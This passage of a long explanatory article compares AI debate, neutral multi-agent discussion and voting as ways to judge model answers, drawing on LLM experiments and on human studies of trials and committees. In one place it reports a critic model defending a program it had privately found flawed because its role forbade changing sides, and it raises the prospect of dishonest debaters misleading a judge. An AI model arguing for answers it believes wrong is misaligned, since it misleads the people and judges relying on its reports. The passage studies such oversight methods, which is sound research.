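| Phi-4-mini | Harder knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 36.4% | 39.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | Everyday facts in several steps (StrategyQA) | 67.6% | 68.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | Legal contracts (CUAD) | 64.4% | 64.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.2% | 72.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harder knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 45.0% | 46.0% |
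| Llama-3.1-8B | Everyday facts in several steps (StrategyQA) | 67.0% | 67.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Legal contracts (CUAD) | 67.2% | 69.8% |

The judge made a large difference only for Phi-4-mini on general knowledge, and the other gains were mostly within the variation between runs. With five or seven agents, the judge sometimes did slightly worse than the vote. The judge, GPT-5-mini, was also a much stronger model than the agents, so it may have recognized right answers without much help from their arguments. Asking GPT-5-mini directly gave 83.4% accuracy on the contract questions, compared with 64.8% when it judged three copies of Phi-4-mini. Part of this gap occurs because the procedure skips the judge whenever the agents agree immediately.

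These results show that a judge can do at least as well as a vote at the end of a discussion. They don't show whether the judge caused the poor results of forced opposition in *M3MAD-Bench*, where the judge was no stronger than the agents and couldn't fall back on a vote. Testing that would require using the same judge at the end of both procedures.

### Why talking may add so little to voting

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) use a mathematical model in *Debate or Vote* to explain why discussion might do no better than a vote. In the model, each agent gives every possible answer a weight. Its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total weight, which is also the probability that it picks that answer. When the agent reads the group's answers, it adds one to an answer's weight each time that answer appears.

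Suppose all the agents start with weight a on the right answer and b on the rest. Their belief in the right answer is

p = a / (a + b)

If n agents answer and k of them are right, everyone's belief becomes

(a + k) / (a + b + n)

Each agent is right with probability p, so the expected value of k is np. Since a is the same as p(a + b), the expected new belief is

(p(a + b) + np) / (a + b + n) = p

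On average, each round of discussion leaves the belief where it was before that round. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

For example, three agents might each start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, making each 60% confident in the right answer.

| Right answers among the three | Probability | Belief after reading them |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 75.0% |
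| 2 | 43.2% | 62.5% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 50.0% |
| 0 | 6.4% | 37.5% |

Discussion makes some groups more confident in the right answer and others less, and the average stays at 60%. A majority vote raises accuracy without any discussion. If three agents are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With five agents, this rises to 68.3%. If the three agents read each other's answers and answer again before voting, the majority is right slightly less often, 64.2% of the time. But voting only helps when agents are right more often than not. If each of three agents is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35.2% of the time.

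In their experiments, Choi and colleagues found that voting accounted for most of the improvement that other researchers had attributed to debate. *M3MAD-Bench* allows a similar check with equal numbers of agents. On the MATH problems, five copies of LLaMA3.1-8B scored 56.8% when they voted without discussion and 57.0% with discussion.

The model assumes that agents count answers and ignore the quality of the reasons. Suppose instead that right answers come with better arguments, so that reading a right answer adds 1.5 to its weight while reading a wrong one adds 1. One round then raises the expected belief in the example from 60% to about 63.5%. Irving and colleagues' argument for debate centres on this same question of whether the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood. Choi and colleagues also found that discussion works better when something biases the revisions towards right answers.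 Their result is therefore a reason to doubt that discussion helps by default, but it doesn't prove that discussion can never help.

### A legal test where discussion did help

*L-MAD* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested neutral discussion on a task closer to judging. Each question gives one or more articles of the Japanese Civil Code and a statement, and the agents decide whether the statement is correct according to the articles. Three agents with different expert roles discussed each question, either until they agreed or for a set number of rounds followed by a vote. The table gives average accuracy over three years of questions, 264 in all.

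| Model | One direct answer | Vote among three, no discussion | Discussion until agreement | Discussion, then a vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 71.9% | 73.1% | 64.5% | 68.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.6% | 83.0% | 87.2% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80.9% | 80.7% | 88.5% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 89.2% | 90.0% | 88.6% | 85.2% |

With Qwen3-30B-A3B, discussion until agreement beat the plain vote by almost eight points, far more than one would expect from Choi and colleagues' model. But the plain vote was a weak baseline because the researchers set the models' randomness very low. Three separate answers would have been nearly identical, and voting can't correct a mistake that all three share. The agents in the discussion also had different roles, unlike the voters, and the roles alone might have produced some of the gain.

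One of the paper's examples closely resembles the museum case. An article bars anyone from cancelling a certain kind of legal act, with an exception. A single agent missed the exception in every run, while the discussing agents found it. But the first of them to speak found it before any other had replied, and the others agreed. The correction must have come from that agent's role, its prompt or chance, rather than from the discussion.

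### How discussing agents mislead each other

The weakest model, Llama3.1-8B, lost more than seven points when its agents had to agree. According to Nguyen and colleagues, one agent would misread an article and the others would accept the misreading as fact. Both 8-billion-parameter models did better when their agents voted at the end, because an agent could then keep a right answer that the others rejected.

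Longer discussions also lowered accuracy. In one example, all three agents correctly accepted a statement that a creditor holding land as security pays the land's management costs unless the contract says otherwise. In the second round, one agent objected that the article doesn't mention contracts that say otherwise. The other two repeated the objection, and the group switched to the wrong answer. Forced opposition could produce the same mistake, but a judge would still hear from an agent assigned to defend the original answer.

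Li and colleagues read 100 wrong answers from the multi-agent methods in *M3MAD-Bench*. In 65 of them, the agents had reinforced each other's false assumptions. In another 17, an agent had given the right answer but the final step did not select it. The remaining cases included agents that gave up a right answer to join a wrong majority, and exchanges that became repetitive.

Mixing different models helped little, even though they might not share the same mistakes. On three sets of text questions, a discussion among different models scored 72.9%, the same as a discussion among copies of the best of them. Under forced opposition, the mixed group scored 62.4%, compared with 66.2% for the best single model.

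Qian's agents had nearly the opposite fault, in that they almost never changed their answers. The difference may come from the models, which were much newer, or from the questions, where no calculation or article of law could prove an answer wrong. In both cases the exchange added little, because agents that conform spread errors as readily as corrections, and agents that never change their answers might as well vote without talking. Qian suggests giving the agents different information or tools so that each has something to tell the others, as debaters do when they can read a story that the judge can't.

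Disagreement between agents can show which verdicts are less reliable, even when no agent changes position. For mid-sized models, Nguyen and colleagues found that unanimous votes were right about 70% of the time and split votes 48% of the time. About a quarter of votes were split. A developer could accept the unanimous verdicts and send the split ones to a person. Pushing agents to agree removes most of this signal, and so does assigning them opposite sides.

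### Verdict's result with opposing arguments

Kalra and Tang report one test in which a Verdict judge reads opposing arguments. The test uses JudgeBench, which gives a judge two responses to the same question and asks which is correct. Four agents argue for and against the two responses, and the judge reads all four arguments before choosing. With GPT-4o in every role, this system scored 63.55%, compared with 56.57% for GPT-4o alone.

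The seven-point gain is encouraging because the task is judging and the model is the same throughout. But the debate system makes five calls and GPT-4o alone makes one, so the gain may come from the extra calls rather than from opposition. Kalra and Tang report no fair comparison with four neutral agents that each write an analysis of the two responses, or with a vote among five separate verdicts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a better model, did as well without any arguments, scoring 64.29%.

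The agents in this test may not have debated. Kalra and Tang call them argument units, not debate units, and agents in the same layer of a Verdict pipeline work independently unless the developer connects them. If nobody connected them, each agent wrote its argument without reading the others' arguments, as in the double consultancy described earlier.

No experiment covered here compares Verdict's debate unit with its conversational unit. The closest evidence comes from other systems, and most of it favours discussion over forced opposition when small models answer questions. None of it involves a strong judge assessing someone else's answer.

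## What have experiments with courts and committees found?

Opposition has worked better in experiments with people than in the experiments with small language models, though the evidence is thin and much of it is old. In a mock trial, hearing the facts from two advocates helped biased judges resist their bias, but advocates did not find more evidence overall than neutral investigators. Committees that had to argue over a plan made better plans than committees that only sought agreement. However, sincere dissent provoked more thought than a role-played objection.

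### Two ways to run a trial

In adversarial procedure, the tradition in England and the United States, each party calls and questions its own witnesses, and the other side then cross-examines them. The judge or jury mostly listens. In inquisitorial procedure, the tradition in continental Europe, the judge leads the questioning, as Damaska (1975) describes in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision*. Witnesses belong to the court and not to a party. A witness first tells the story freely, then the judge asks questions, and the parties may add a few at the end. The judge prepares by reading a file that summarises what each witness knows.

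Damaska sees weaknesses in both systems. The file gives the judge a theory of the case before the trial starts, and the judge may then accept testimony that fits the theory more readily. A judge who only listens can wait longer before forming a view. But lawyers who rehearse witnesses can change what the witnesses remember without anyone meaning to lie, and a fact that suits neither party may never come up. Cross-examination can also make a reliable witness look doubtful, and in the experiments that Engel (2022) reviews in *Judicial Decision-Making*, it did little to guard against mistaken eyewitnesses.

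Adversarial and inquisitorial systems differ less in practice than in name. In *Procedural Justice*, Diamond and Zeisel (1977) point out that European trials also set a prosecutor against a defence lawyer, and that the lawyers propose most of the evidence in both systems. Neither system resembles a neutral discussion, and neither do the laboratory versions of inquisitorial procedure, in which neutral presenters or investigators report to the judge without discussing the case.

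### Does hearing two advocates reduce a judge's bias?

John Thibaut, Laurens Walker and Allan Lind ran the best-known experiment in 1972. College students judged whether a man who had used force in a tavern fight had acted in lawful self-defence. To bias half of the students, the researchers first read them a series of cases in which this kind of act was mostly unlawful. All the students then heard the same 50 statements of fact, 25 suggesting that the man had acted lawfully and 25 that he had not. In the adversarial version, a prosecutor presented one set and a defence lawyer the other. In the inquisitorial version, one person presented both sets, one after the other.

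The number of presenters made no significant difference to the verdicts of unbiased judges. Biased judges gave significantly more guilty verdicts when one person presented everything. The gap was widest halfway through, among judges who had heard only the incriminating facts. Diamond and Zeisel suggest that people discount what a partisan tells them, but assume that a single presenter is balanced and so listen less critically.

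Because the facts were identical, the effect must come from who presented them. This makes the result unusually clear, but the experiment measured bias rather than accuracy. Damaska objects that the case had no correct verdict, so the judges who followed their bias may have been right. Suppose half of all defendants are guilty, and adversarial presentation lowers the conviction rate by ten percentage points for guilty and innocent alike. Fewer innocent people are convicted, but more guilty people are acquitted, so the share of correct verdicts stays the same. Damaska also notes that the judges did not have to decide whether any statement was true. He thinks the experiment resembled closing speeches more than the presentation of evidence.

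The side that went last also had more influence. Engel reports the same effect in later experiments on judging, and it appeared in some of the model debates in earlier sections.

Few researchers have followed this up. Guerra, Massenot and colleagues (2022) knew of only four earlier experiments that compared the two systems on fact-finding, the latest from 2014. A compromise may work better than either system. Schunemann and Bandilla (1989), in *Perseverance in Courtroom Decisions*, reviewed American and German simulations and concluded that judges process information most objectively when they lead the questioning but have not seen the file. Such judges still take an active role, but they don't begin the trial with a theory of the case formed from the file.

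### Do advocates search harder?

Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, tested the claim that partisan lawyers find more facts. They asked 104 first-year law students to act as attorneys in a case where a man had stabbed a friend with a piece of glass after the friend knocked him to the floor. The students could buy facts from the experimenter in five rounds. Each new fact cost more points than the last, and spending points appeared to reduce the students' pay.

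Half the students were advocates, whose pay depended partly on winning. The other half were told to help the judge reach "as fair and accurate a decision as possible", and the verdict did not affect their pay. The experimenters arranged for 25%, 50% or 75% of the facts a student found to favour that student's side. (For two neutral investigators, they picked one party arbitrarily as the "side".) The table gives the average number of facts each student bought when both attorneys had the same role.

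| Share of facts favourable | Neutral investigator | Advocate |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 19.0 | 27.5 |
| 50% | 21.6 | 19.6 |
| 75% | 23.5 | 17.0 |

Advocates bought significantly more facts than neutral investigators only when the evidence was going against them. In a lopsided case, the two advocates together bought 44.5 facts and two neutral investigators bought 42.5. In a balanced case, the advocates bought fewer, 39.2 against 43.2. Opposition moved effort from the stronger side to the weaker one and hardly changed the total. The number of different facts that reached the judge did not differ reliably either. The neutral investigators searched about as much as the advocates without any reward for the outcome, which counts against the economic argument that neutral investigators lack a reason to search.

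The two kinds of attorney differed far more in the facts they passed on. Neutral investigators gave the judge nearly the same mix of facts they had found, while advocates left out almost everything that hurt their clients. The next table shows the share of the presented facts that favoured one party. The researchers also tested a mixed system, in which that party had an advocate and the other attorney was neutral.

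| Share favouring the party, as found | Two neutral investigators | One advocate, one neutral investigator | Two advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 33% | 36% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| 75% | 75% | 88% | 64% |

The losing advocate's extra searching explains the last column. In the lopsided case, the losing advocate bought 27.5 facts, and a quarter of them, about 7, were worth presenting. The winning advocate bought 17, and three quarters of them, about 13, were worth presenting. The losing side therefore had 7 of the 20 presentable facts, or 35%, close to the 36% that the judge saw. If both had searched equally hard, their omissions would have cancelled out and the judge would have seen the true 25%.

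Lind and colleagues regard this help for the weaker side as a safeguard in case the first facts found are unrepresentative. If 40% of all the facts in a case favour the defendant but only 25% of the first ones found do, two advocates would bring the judge closer to the truth than two neutral investigators would. If 25% is the true figure, though, the advocates make a clear case look doubtful. A judge who goes by the balance of the evidence would reach the same verdict whether 64% or 75% of it was against the defendant, but one who convicts only above 70% would acquit at 64% and convict at 75%.

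The mixed system, in which only one party had an advocate, always favoured that party, by about ten points. A proposer-critic debate has a similar structure if the proposer has to defend its answer and the critic can report whatever it finds.

Real lawyers may behave differently from the students. Diamond and Zeisel point out that each student had only one case, while a busy public defender might settle a weak case and spend the time on a better one. This objection matters less for AI debaters, which have no other clients.

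### Who knows the hidden fact?

In the 1973 experiment, either attorney could buy the facts. In many disputes, though, one party knows something damaging and hopes that nobody asks about it. Michael Block, Jeffrey Parker and colleagues compared inquisitorial and adversarial procedures in such disputes in 2000. They found that inquisitorial procedure uncovered more when only one party had the information, while adversarial procedure did better when the opponent also had some clue to it.

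This makes sense, because an opponent can press only on points he suspects. A buyer who doesn't know that a car was once in a flood has no reason to ask the seller about water damage, though a judge who questions every seller about the car's history might learn of it. If the buyer has noticed rust under the carpet, he will focus his questions on that. In the AI experiments with hidden stories, both debaters could read the whole text, which is the most favourable arrangement for debate and may partly explain why debate did well there.

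*Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making in the Absence of Successful Fact Finding* (Block and Parker, 2000) found that when the decisive fact did not come out, people deciding under adversarial procedure were more inclined to divide the money equally between the parties. An equal split is a natural response to two opposed stories and no proof, but it rewards a party that has hidden the truth.

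### What taking a side does to the advocate

People assigned to argue one side privately come to favour it. Spamann (2019), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, randomly assigned law students to one side of a classroom argument and asked them to predict the outcome. Within 40 minutes of receiving their roles, they overestimated their own side's chances. Reminding them that prediction requires more neutrality than advocacy did not help. In *Role Induced Bias in Court*, the bias persisted even after people stopped acting as prosecutor or defence counsel, and when they expected a substantial payment for accuracy.

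Investigators are affected in the same way. USC Gould School of Law describes an experiment by Professor Simon in which people who investigated for one side reached polarised conclusions, while those with neutral instructions fell in between. *Bias in the courtroom*, from UVA Health, reports an experiment that found bias even among forensic experts, who have a duty to be impartial. Those who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to rate sex offenders as more dangerous than those who believed they were working for the defence.

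Assigning sides already keeps a human judge from hearing what the advocates really think. Arguing a side probably also changes their opinions, so asking them privately after the debate is too late. Anyone who wants both the arguments and the advocates' honest opinions should ask for the opinions first.

### Arguing over a plan in a committee

In a committee, the people who argue also make the decision. Management researchers have compared three ways of organising this, usually with a written case about a company that needs a new strategy.

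In devil's advocacy, one person or subgroup attacks a proposed plan without having to offer another. In dialectical inquiry, a second subgroup develops a rival plan from opposite assumptions, and the two sides debate. In consensus discussion, members talk freely until they all accept a plan.

In 1986, David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared groups that used dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy or consensus. Groups that used either of the first two methods, which build in conflict, produced better recommendations and assumptions than consensus groups. Dialectical inquiry produced better assumptions than devil's advocacy. However, members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their group's decision more readily and were keener to keep working together.

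A second experiment used middle managers on fast career tracks instead of students. *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches to Strategic Decision Making* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) again found that dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy produced significantly better decisions than consensus, but that group members accepted those decisions less. This time, dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy did not differ. With practice, groups using any of the three methods decided better and faster, and their members reacted more favourably.

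The gain seems to come from making better use of what members already know. *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) compared each group's plan with the plans its members had made alone. Both kinds of conflict group outperformed their average member, and their recommendations were also better than their best member's. Consensus groups did not significantly outperform even their average member.

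It is unclear whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry works better. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, by Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, studied 25 groups and found that devil's advocacy produced better assumptions but took longer. In *The Boundaries Extended* (1991), students and experienced managers played a business game, and dialectical inquiry left their companies best placed for the long term. Unlike participants in the earlier experiments, they were also more satisfied with dialectical inquiry than with consensus.

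Some results come from comparing opposition with a weaker baseline, the "expert approach". *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* explains that in this approach the group works from the analyses and proposals of staff experts. Nobody is assigned to oppose these proposals, so the baseline is closer to consultancy than to neutral discussion. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found devil's advocacy better than the expert approach, and Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, summarise past research as favouring both conflict techniques over it. These findings support hearing a second side, but unlike the experiments by Schweiger and his co-workers, they don't show that opposition beats open discussion.

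These results seem to contradict those for language models, where neutral discussion beat forced opposition, but the procedures differ. A conflict group in these experiments first argues, then revises its plan and agrees on a final version, so no judge has to choose between a right answer and a wrong one. The closest AI method in the previous section is criticism and revision, which did better than both discussion and forced opposition. The tasks differ too. An objection to a correct sum can only do harm, but an objection to a good company strategy can still improve it, because a strategy has no single right answer.

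None of these committee studies compared discussion with a plain vote, but Engel describes an experiment on panels of judges by Van Dijk, Sonnemans and colleagues (2014) that did. Panels made fewer errors than individual judges, but adding up the members' votes was enough to get this benefit. Deliberation also improved the decisions that members later made alone.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

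The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that a person playing devil's advocate could substitute for someone who really disagreed. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of her experiments. Each participant considered how much compensation to award in a case and learned that two others also favored a low award. A fourth person either agreed or argued for a high award. Some participants believed this dissenter was sincere, while others believed the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The dissenter's preprogrammed arguments were identical in both cases.

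Afterwards, participants wrote down their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of more support for their original view, whereas sincere dissent led people to consider other possibilities.

One explanation is that sincere disagreement is itself evidence that you may be wrong. If a person or model was assigned to disagree, only the arguments can change your mind.

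Insincerity can't fully explain why devil's advocates help groups less than real dissenters do. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) varied what the group knew about the devil's advocate's real opinion. In one condition, the group knew the advocate believed the position he was arguing for, which should have made his dissent as informative as anyone's. Sincere dissent from someone with no assigned role still led to more and better solutions than any version of the role, so playing a part seems to weaken an objection even when the speaker means it.

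In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth argues that a person who truly believes something different stimulates your own thinking, and that you can't really argue with someone who is pretending. Someone who is pretending has no belief for you to change, so you have less reason to work out where you disagree. Nemeth also says that a majority's power lies in its unanimity, and that a single challenger frees others to think for themselves even if the challenger is wrong. A devil's advocate may fail to do this because everyone knows the group still agrees. Members may even feel that they have heard the other side and can stop worrying about it.

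Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found a similar difference in 2002 with 201 employees and managers, who worked in groups of three. The researchers measured how much each group sought information that supported the option it already preferred. Groups whose members had sincerely favoured different options showed less of this bias. Devil's advocacy was less effective than sincere disagreement at preventing it.

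Varol (2018) overstates the findings of this kind of research in concluding that devil's advocacy "doesn't work". Nemeth's team measured thoughts and solutions, and Schulz-Hardt's team measured the search for information, so neither tested the quality of a final plan, as Schweiger's team did. Nemeth's groups could also ignore their lone devil's advocate, while Schweiger's had to answer the criticism before they could finish. An assigned critic is a poor substitute for a sincere one, but when all the members of a committee agree, none of them can be a sincere critic.

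## Which judges gain from a debate?

A debate seems to help most when the judge is poor at assessing an answer alone but can check an objection that someone else raises. In experiments by Elasky and colleagues, three of five model judges gained about 15 points from a critic and the other two gained nothing. In a separate experiment, people became more accurate after a debate, while most model judges did not.

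### Five pairs of models

Elasky and colleagues hid nothing from the judge. They used 976 competition programming problems, where an answer is right if the program passes a set of hidden tests, and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid, getting every cell right.

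In each pair of models, the stronger one played both the proposer and the critic, and the weaker one judged whether the answer was right. The baseline was open consultancy.

| Debater / judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Gain in macro-F1 over consultancy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% / 12.5% | 14.0 points (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% / 28.8% | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
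| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 73.7% / 65.2% | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 67.7% / 59.0% | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

Judges gained mostly by accepting fewer wrong answers. In the three pairs that gained, the share of verdicts that accepted a wrong answer fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the share that rejected a right answer hardly changed. Accepting a wrong answer is also the mistake that does the most harm in training.

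On the programming problems, giving the judge more text to read doesn't explain the result. Elasky and colleagues gave the two Qwen judges a second consultant, which solved the problem independently and defended its own answer. The larger judge's score rose by 2.1 points, which could be chance, and the smaller judge's score fell by 5.6.

### A better critic and a judge that checks

Elasky and colleagues infer that a judge gains only if the critic can tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge can from the answer alone. The judge must also check the criticism instead of just summarizing it.

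The critic's advantage was close to zero in both pairs that gained nothing (0.7 points for the smaller Qwen models and slightly negative for gpt-oss). The debater model was better at checking answers than at producing them in all five pairs, so that alone isn't enough for a pair to gain from debate.

Claude Opus read the transcripts and recorded whether each judge did work of its own, such as tracing a program or building a counterexample. Among correct verdicts, the three judges that gained from debate did this at least 88% of the time after both consultancy and debate. The gpt-oss judge did it in 82% of cases after consultancy but only 31% after debate, and the smallest Qwen judge dropped from 67% to 53%. The presence of a critic apparently led these two judges to do less checking of their own.

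No person has checked Claude's labels, and five pairs are very few. The critic's advantage and the judge's checking also failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment can't show whether one matters more. Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis.

Their error counts suggest a simpler interpretation. The table gives the share of answers each judge got wrong and the share the critic got wrong when it chose whether to agree.

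| Debater / judge | Judge, answer only | Judge, consultancy | Judge, debate | Critic alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 24.2% | 19.2% | 8.3% | 9.1% |
| Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 37.0% | 30.3% | 19.3% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 21.7% | 19.5% | 12.1% | 10.7% |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 16.7% | 18.1% | 16.9% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 25.1% | 23.6% | 22.4% | 23.7% |

The judges that gained ended up about as accurate as their critics. A developer who trusts the critic could therefore use its verdict without a judge and lose little accuracy. The judge is worth keeping when the critic might be dishonest, but these experiments had no dishonest critics. The gpt-oss judge made fewer errors than its critic, so it lost little by not following the critic.

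### A wrong tree and a missing zero

Two of the published transcripts show what checking looks like, although one of them doesn't quite show what Elasky and colleagues take from it.

The problem in that transcript concerns trees, in which every point except the root hangs from another point. The size of a point's subtree is the number of points in it, including the point itself and every point below it. Given a number of points n and a target s, the program must build a tree whose subtree sizes add up to s, or print "No" if there is none. With three points, the sum can only be 5, when two points hang from the root (3 + 1 + 1), or 6, when the points form a chain (3 + 2 + 1). In general the smallest sum is 2n − 1, but the proposer's program rejected only sums below n, so for three points it failed to reject 3 and 4.

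When the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, was given only the program, it traced the three examples in the problem and one easy case, found no fault and accepted the program. After the debate, it tried an input that neither debater had used, three points with a target of 3. The program printed "Yes" and a tree whose sizes add up to 5, so the judge correctly rejected it.

Elasky and colleagues credit the critic with supplying the 2n − 1 bound. In the full transcript, however, the critic had declared the program correct. It worked out the bound while preparing its first speech and noticed that the program might fail, but it kept defending the program because its instructions forbade it to change sides. Its private reasoning then leaked into the speech, where the judge could read it. The judge marked both the program and the critic as wrong. The debate may well have helped here, but it did so through the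 leaked reasoning, and the rule against changing sides nearly hid the mistake.

The other transcript comes from the gpt-oss pair. The task is to find how many points must be blocked for a given n. The program starts with m at 1, doubles it until it is at least n, and prints 4m. When n is 0, m stays at 1 and the program prints 4, but the right answer is 1 because only the origin needs blocking. The critic argued that the program was wrong, and in its last speech it named n = 0 as the case that fails, though it wrongly said the program would print 0.

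The judge would have seen the error if it had traced the few lines of code with n = 0. Instead, it drew up a table of checks, in which it wrote that the program has a special rule for n = 0 and prints 1. The program has no such rule. The judge accepted the program with 99% confidence and said the critic was wrong.

### A stronger judge needs the critic less

Judges also report errors that don't exist. In one debate, both debaters correctly agreed that a program worked, but the Qwen judge rejected it, claiming that it overwrote the last item in a list. The line just above the supposed bug prevents this. Elasky and colleagues suspected that their prompt was the cause, because it told the judge to distrust the proposer's defense and to trace an example itself. They removed these instructions and reran the judging. They also tried the debaters' own model, Qwen3.5-122B, as the judge. The table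 gives macro-F1 for the same debates on programming problems.

| Judge and prompt | Answer only | Consultancy | Debate | Gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35B, original prompt | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 points |
| 35B, simpler prompt | 0.746 | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 |
| 122B, original prompt | 0.801 | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 |
| 122B, simpler prompt | 0.788 | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 (could be chance) |

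The score after debate barely changes from row to row, but the gain shrinks because the judge's score without a critic rises. About half of the original 14-point gain came from a prompt that made the judge worse at assessing an answer alone, and Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 points as the safer estimate for this pair. They did not repeat the test on the logic puzzles, so the gains there may also depend on the prompt.

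The simpler prompt doesn't help every judge. It lowered the gpt-oss judge's score in every procedure, partly because the judge returned more verdicts in a broken format.

If a stronger judge is available, it is probably worth trying before adding a critic. The 122B judge scored 0.801 when it read only the answer, a little below the 35B judge's 0.833 with a full debate. This option isn't available when the model being judged is already the strongest one, which is the situation debate was meant for.

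### Eight pairs against answer-only judging

In June 2026, Elasky and colleagues added three pairs on competition mathematics to their online post. The updated table includes answer-only judging, which is a harder baseline to beat than consultancy in several rows.

| Task | Debater / judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Debate | Debate minus answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 | +18.7 points |
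| Logic | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 | +15.2 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 | +17.2 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 | +0.2 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 | +1.0 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 | +4.9 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 | −0.4 |
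| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 | −5.0 |

Debate clearly beats answer-only judging in four of the eight pairs and is level or behind in the rest. In mathematics, consultancy scored 7 to 11 points below answer-only judging with all three pairs, because the proposer's speeches persuaded the judge to agree. The gpt-oss judge therefore gains six points from debate compared with consultancy, but nothing compared with answer-only judging. Kenton and colleagues found the same pattern in their earlier experiments without a hidden article.

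The mathematics results are also the least secure. Elasky and colleagues left mathematics out because the tests grade only the final number, which may be right even when the argument is poor. In a pilot debate on a problem about handing out candies, the critic checked the arithmetic and endorsed a wrong answer of 300 without asking whether the proposer had understood the question.

As discussed in an earlier section, Julian Michael objected that macro-F1 favors a judge with more evenly split verdicts, and the reply was that Youden's J confirms the gains. Michael also asked for plain accuracy. Compared with consultancy, debate raised accuracy by 10.8 and 10.9 points on the logic puzzles and by 7.6 points for the larger Qwen pair on programming. In mathematics, it raised accuracy by 5.0 points for gpt-oss and 2.5 points for the larger Qwen pair. The other three differences were between 0.6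 and 1.5 points and could be due to chance.

The gains remain when measured by accuracy instead of macro-F1, but some look smaller. For the larger Qwen pair on programming, a gain of 14 points in macro-F1 is 7.6 points in accuracy, because about three quarters of the proposer's answers were right and accuracy counts every answer equally. The wrong answers, where debate helped most, therefore get little weight. Which figure is more useful depends on how much harm a wrongly accepted answer does.

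The results also depend on the choice of tasks. In an earlier experiment on BigCodeBench, another set of programming problems, after a debate the judge accepted 90% of the programs that failed the tests, compared with 30% when it saw only the answer. Elasky and colleagues traced this to faults in the tests. One problem requires a series of dates that includes both the start and the end, so 1 to 10 January should give ten dates, but the test requires nine. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten, and the judge accepted them, but the programs failed the test. An automated review flagged 646 of the 1,140 problems. The explanation is plausible, but the published gains come from the tasks left after the researchers discarded several others for bad labels or for being too easy.

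### One review does most of the work

Almost all of the benefit comes from the critic's opening, in which it states whether it agrees and why. When the judge saw the answer and this opening but not the later speeches, the three pairs that gained in the original experiment scored within about 1.3 points of their scores with a full debate, and between 94% and 99% of the verdicts were the same.

Further speeches had a visible effect only on the smallest Qwen judge. They changed 132 of its 988 verdicts on programming problems, 104 of them from rejection to acceptance, but its error rate stayed almost the same.

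Leaving out the speeches saves money. For the larger Qwen pair, a full debate on a programming problem cost about 5.9 cents, judging the answer with a single review cost 2.1 cents, and judging the answer alone cost 1.6 cents, not counting the cost of producing the answer. In the experiments with hidden stories, extra rounds were also of little value to model judges, so a developer who wants one verdict per answer can reasonably start with a single review.

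This advice applies to cooperative models. A critic that has made an honest mistake gains little from a second speech, especially if it isn't allowed to change sides. When a debater is lying, its opponent may need a reply to expose the lie, as Alice did in Irving and colleagues' example of the cat's eye. Elasky and colleagues did not test this case.

### People who judged one debate each

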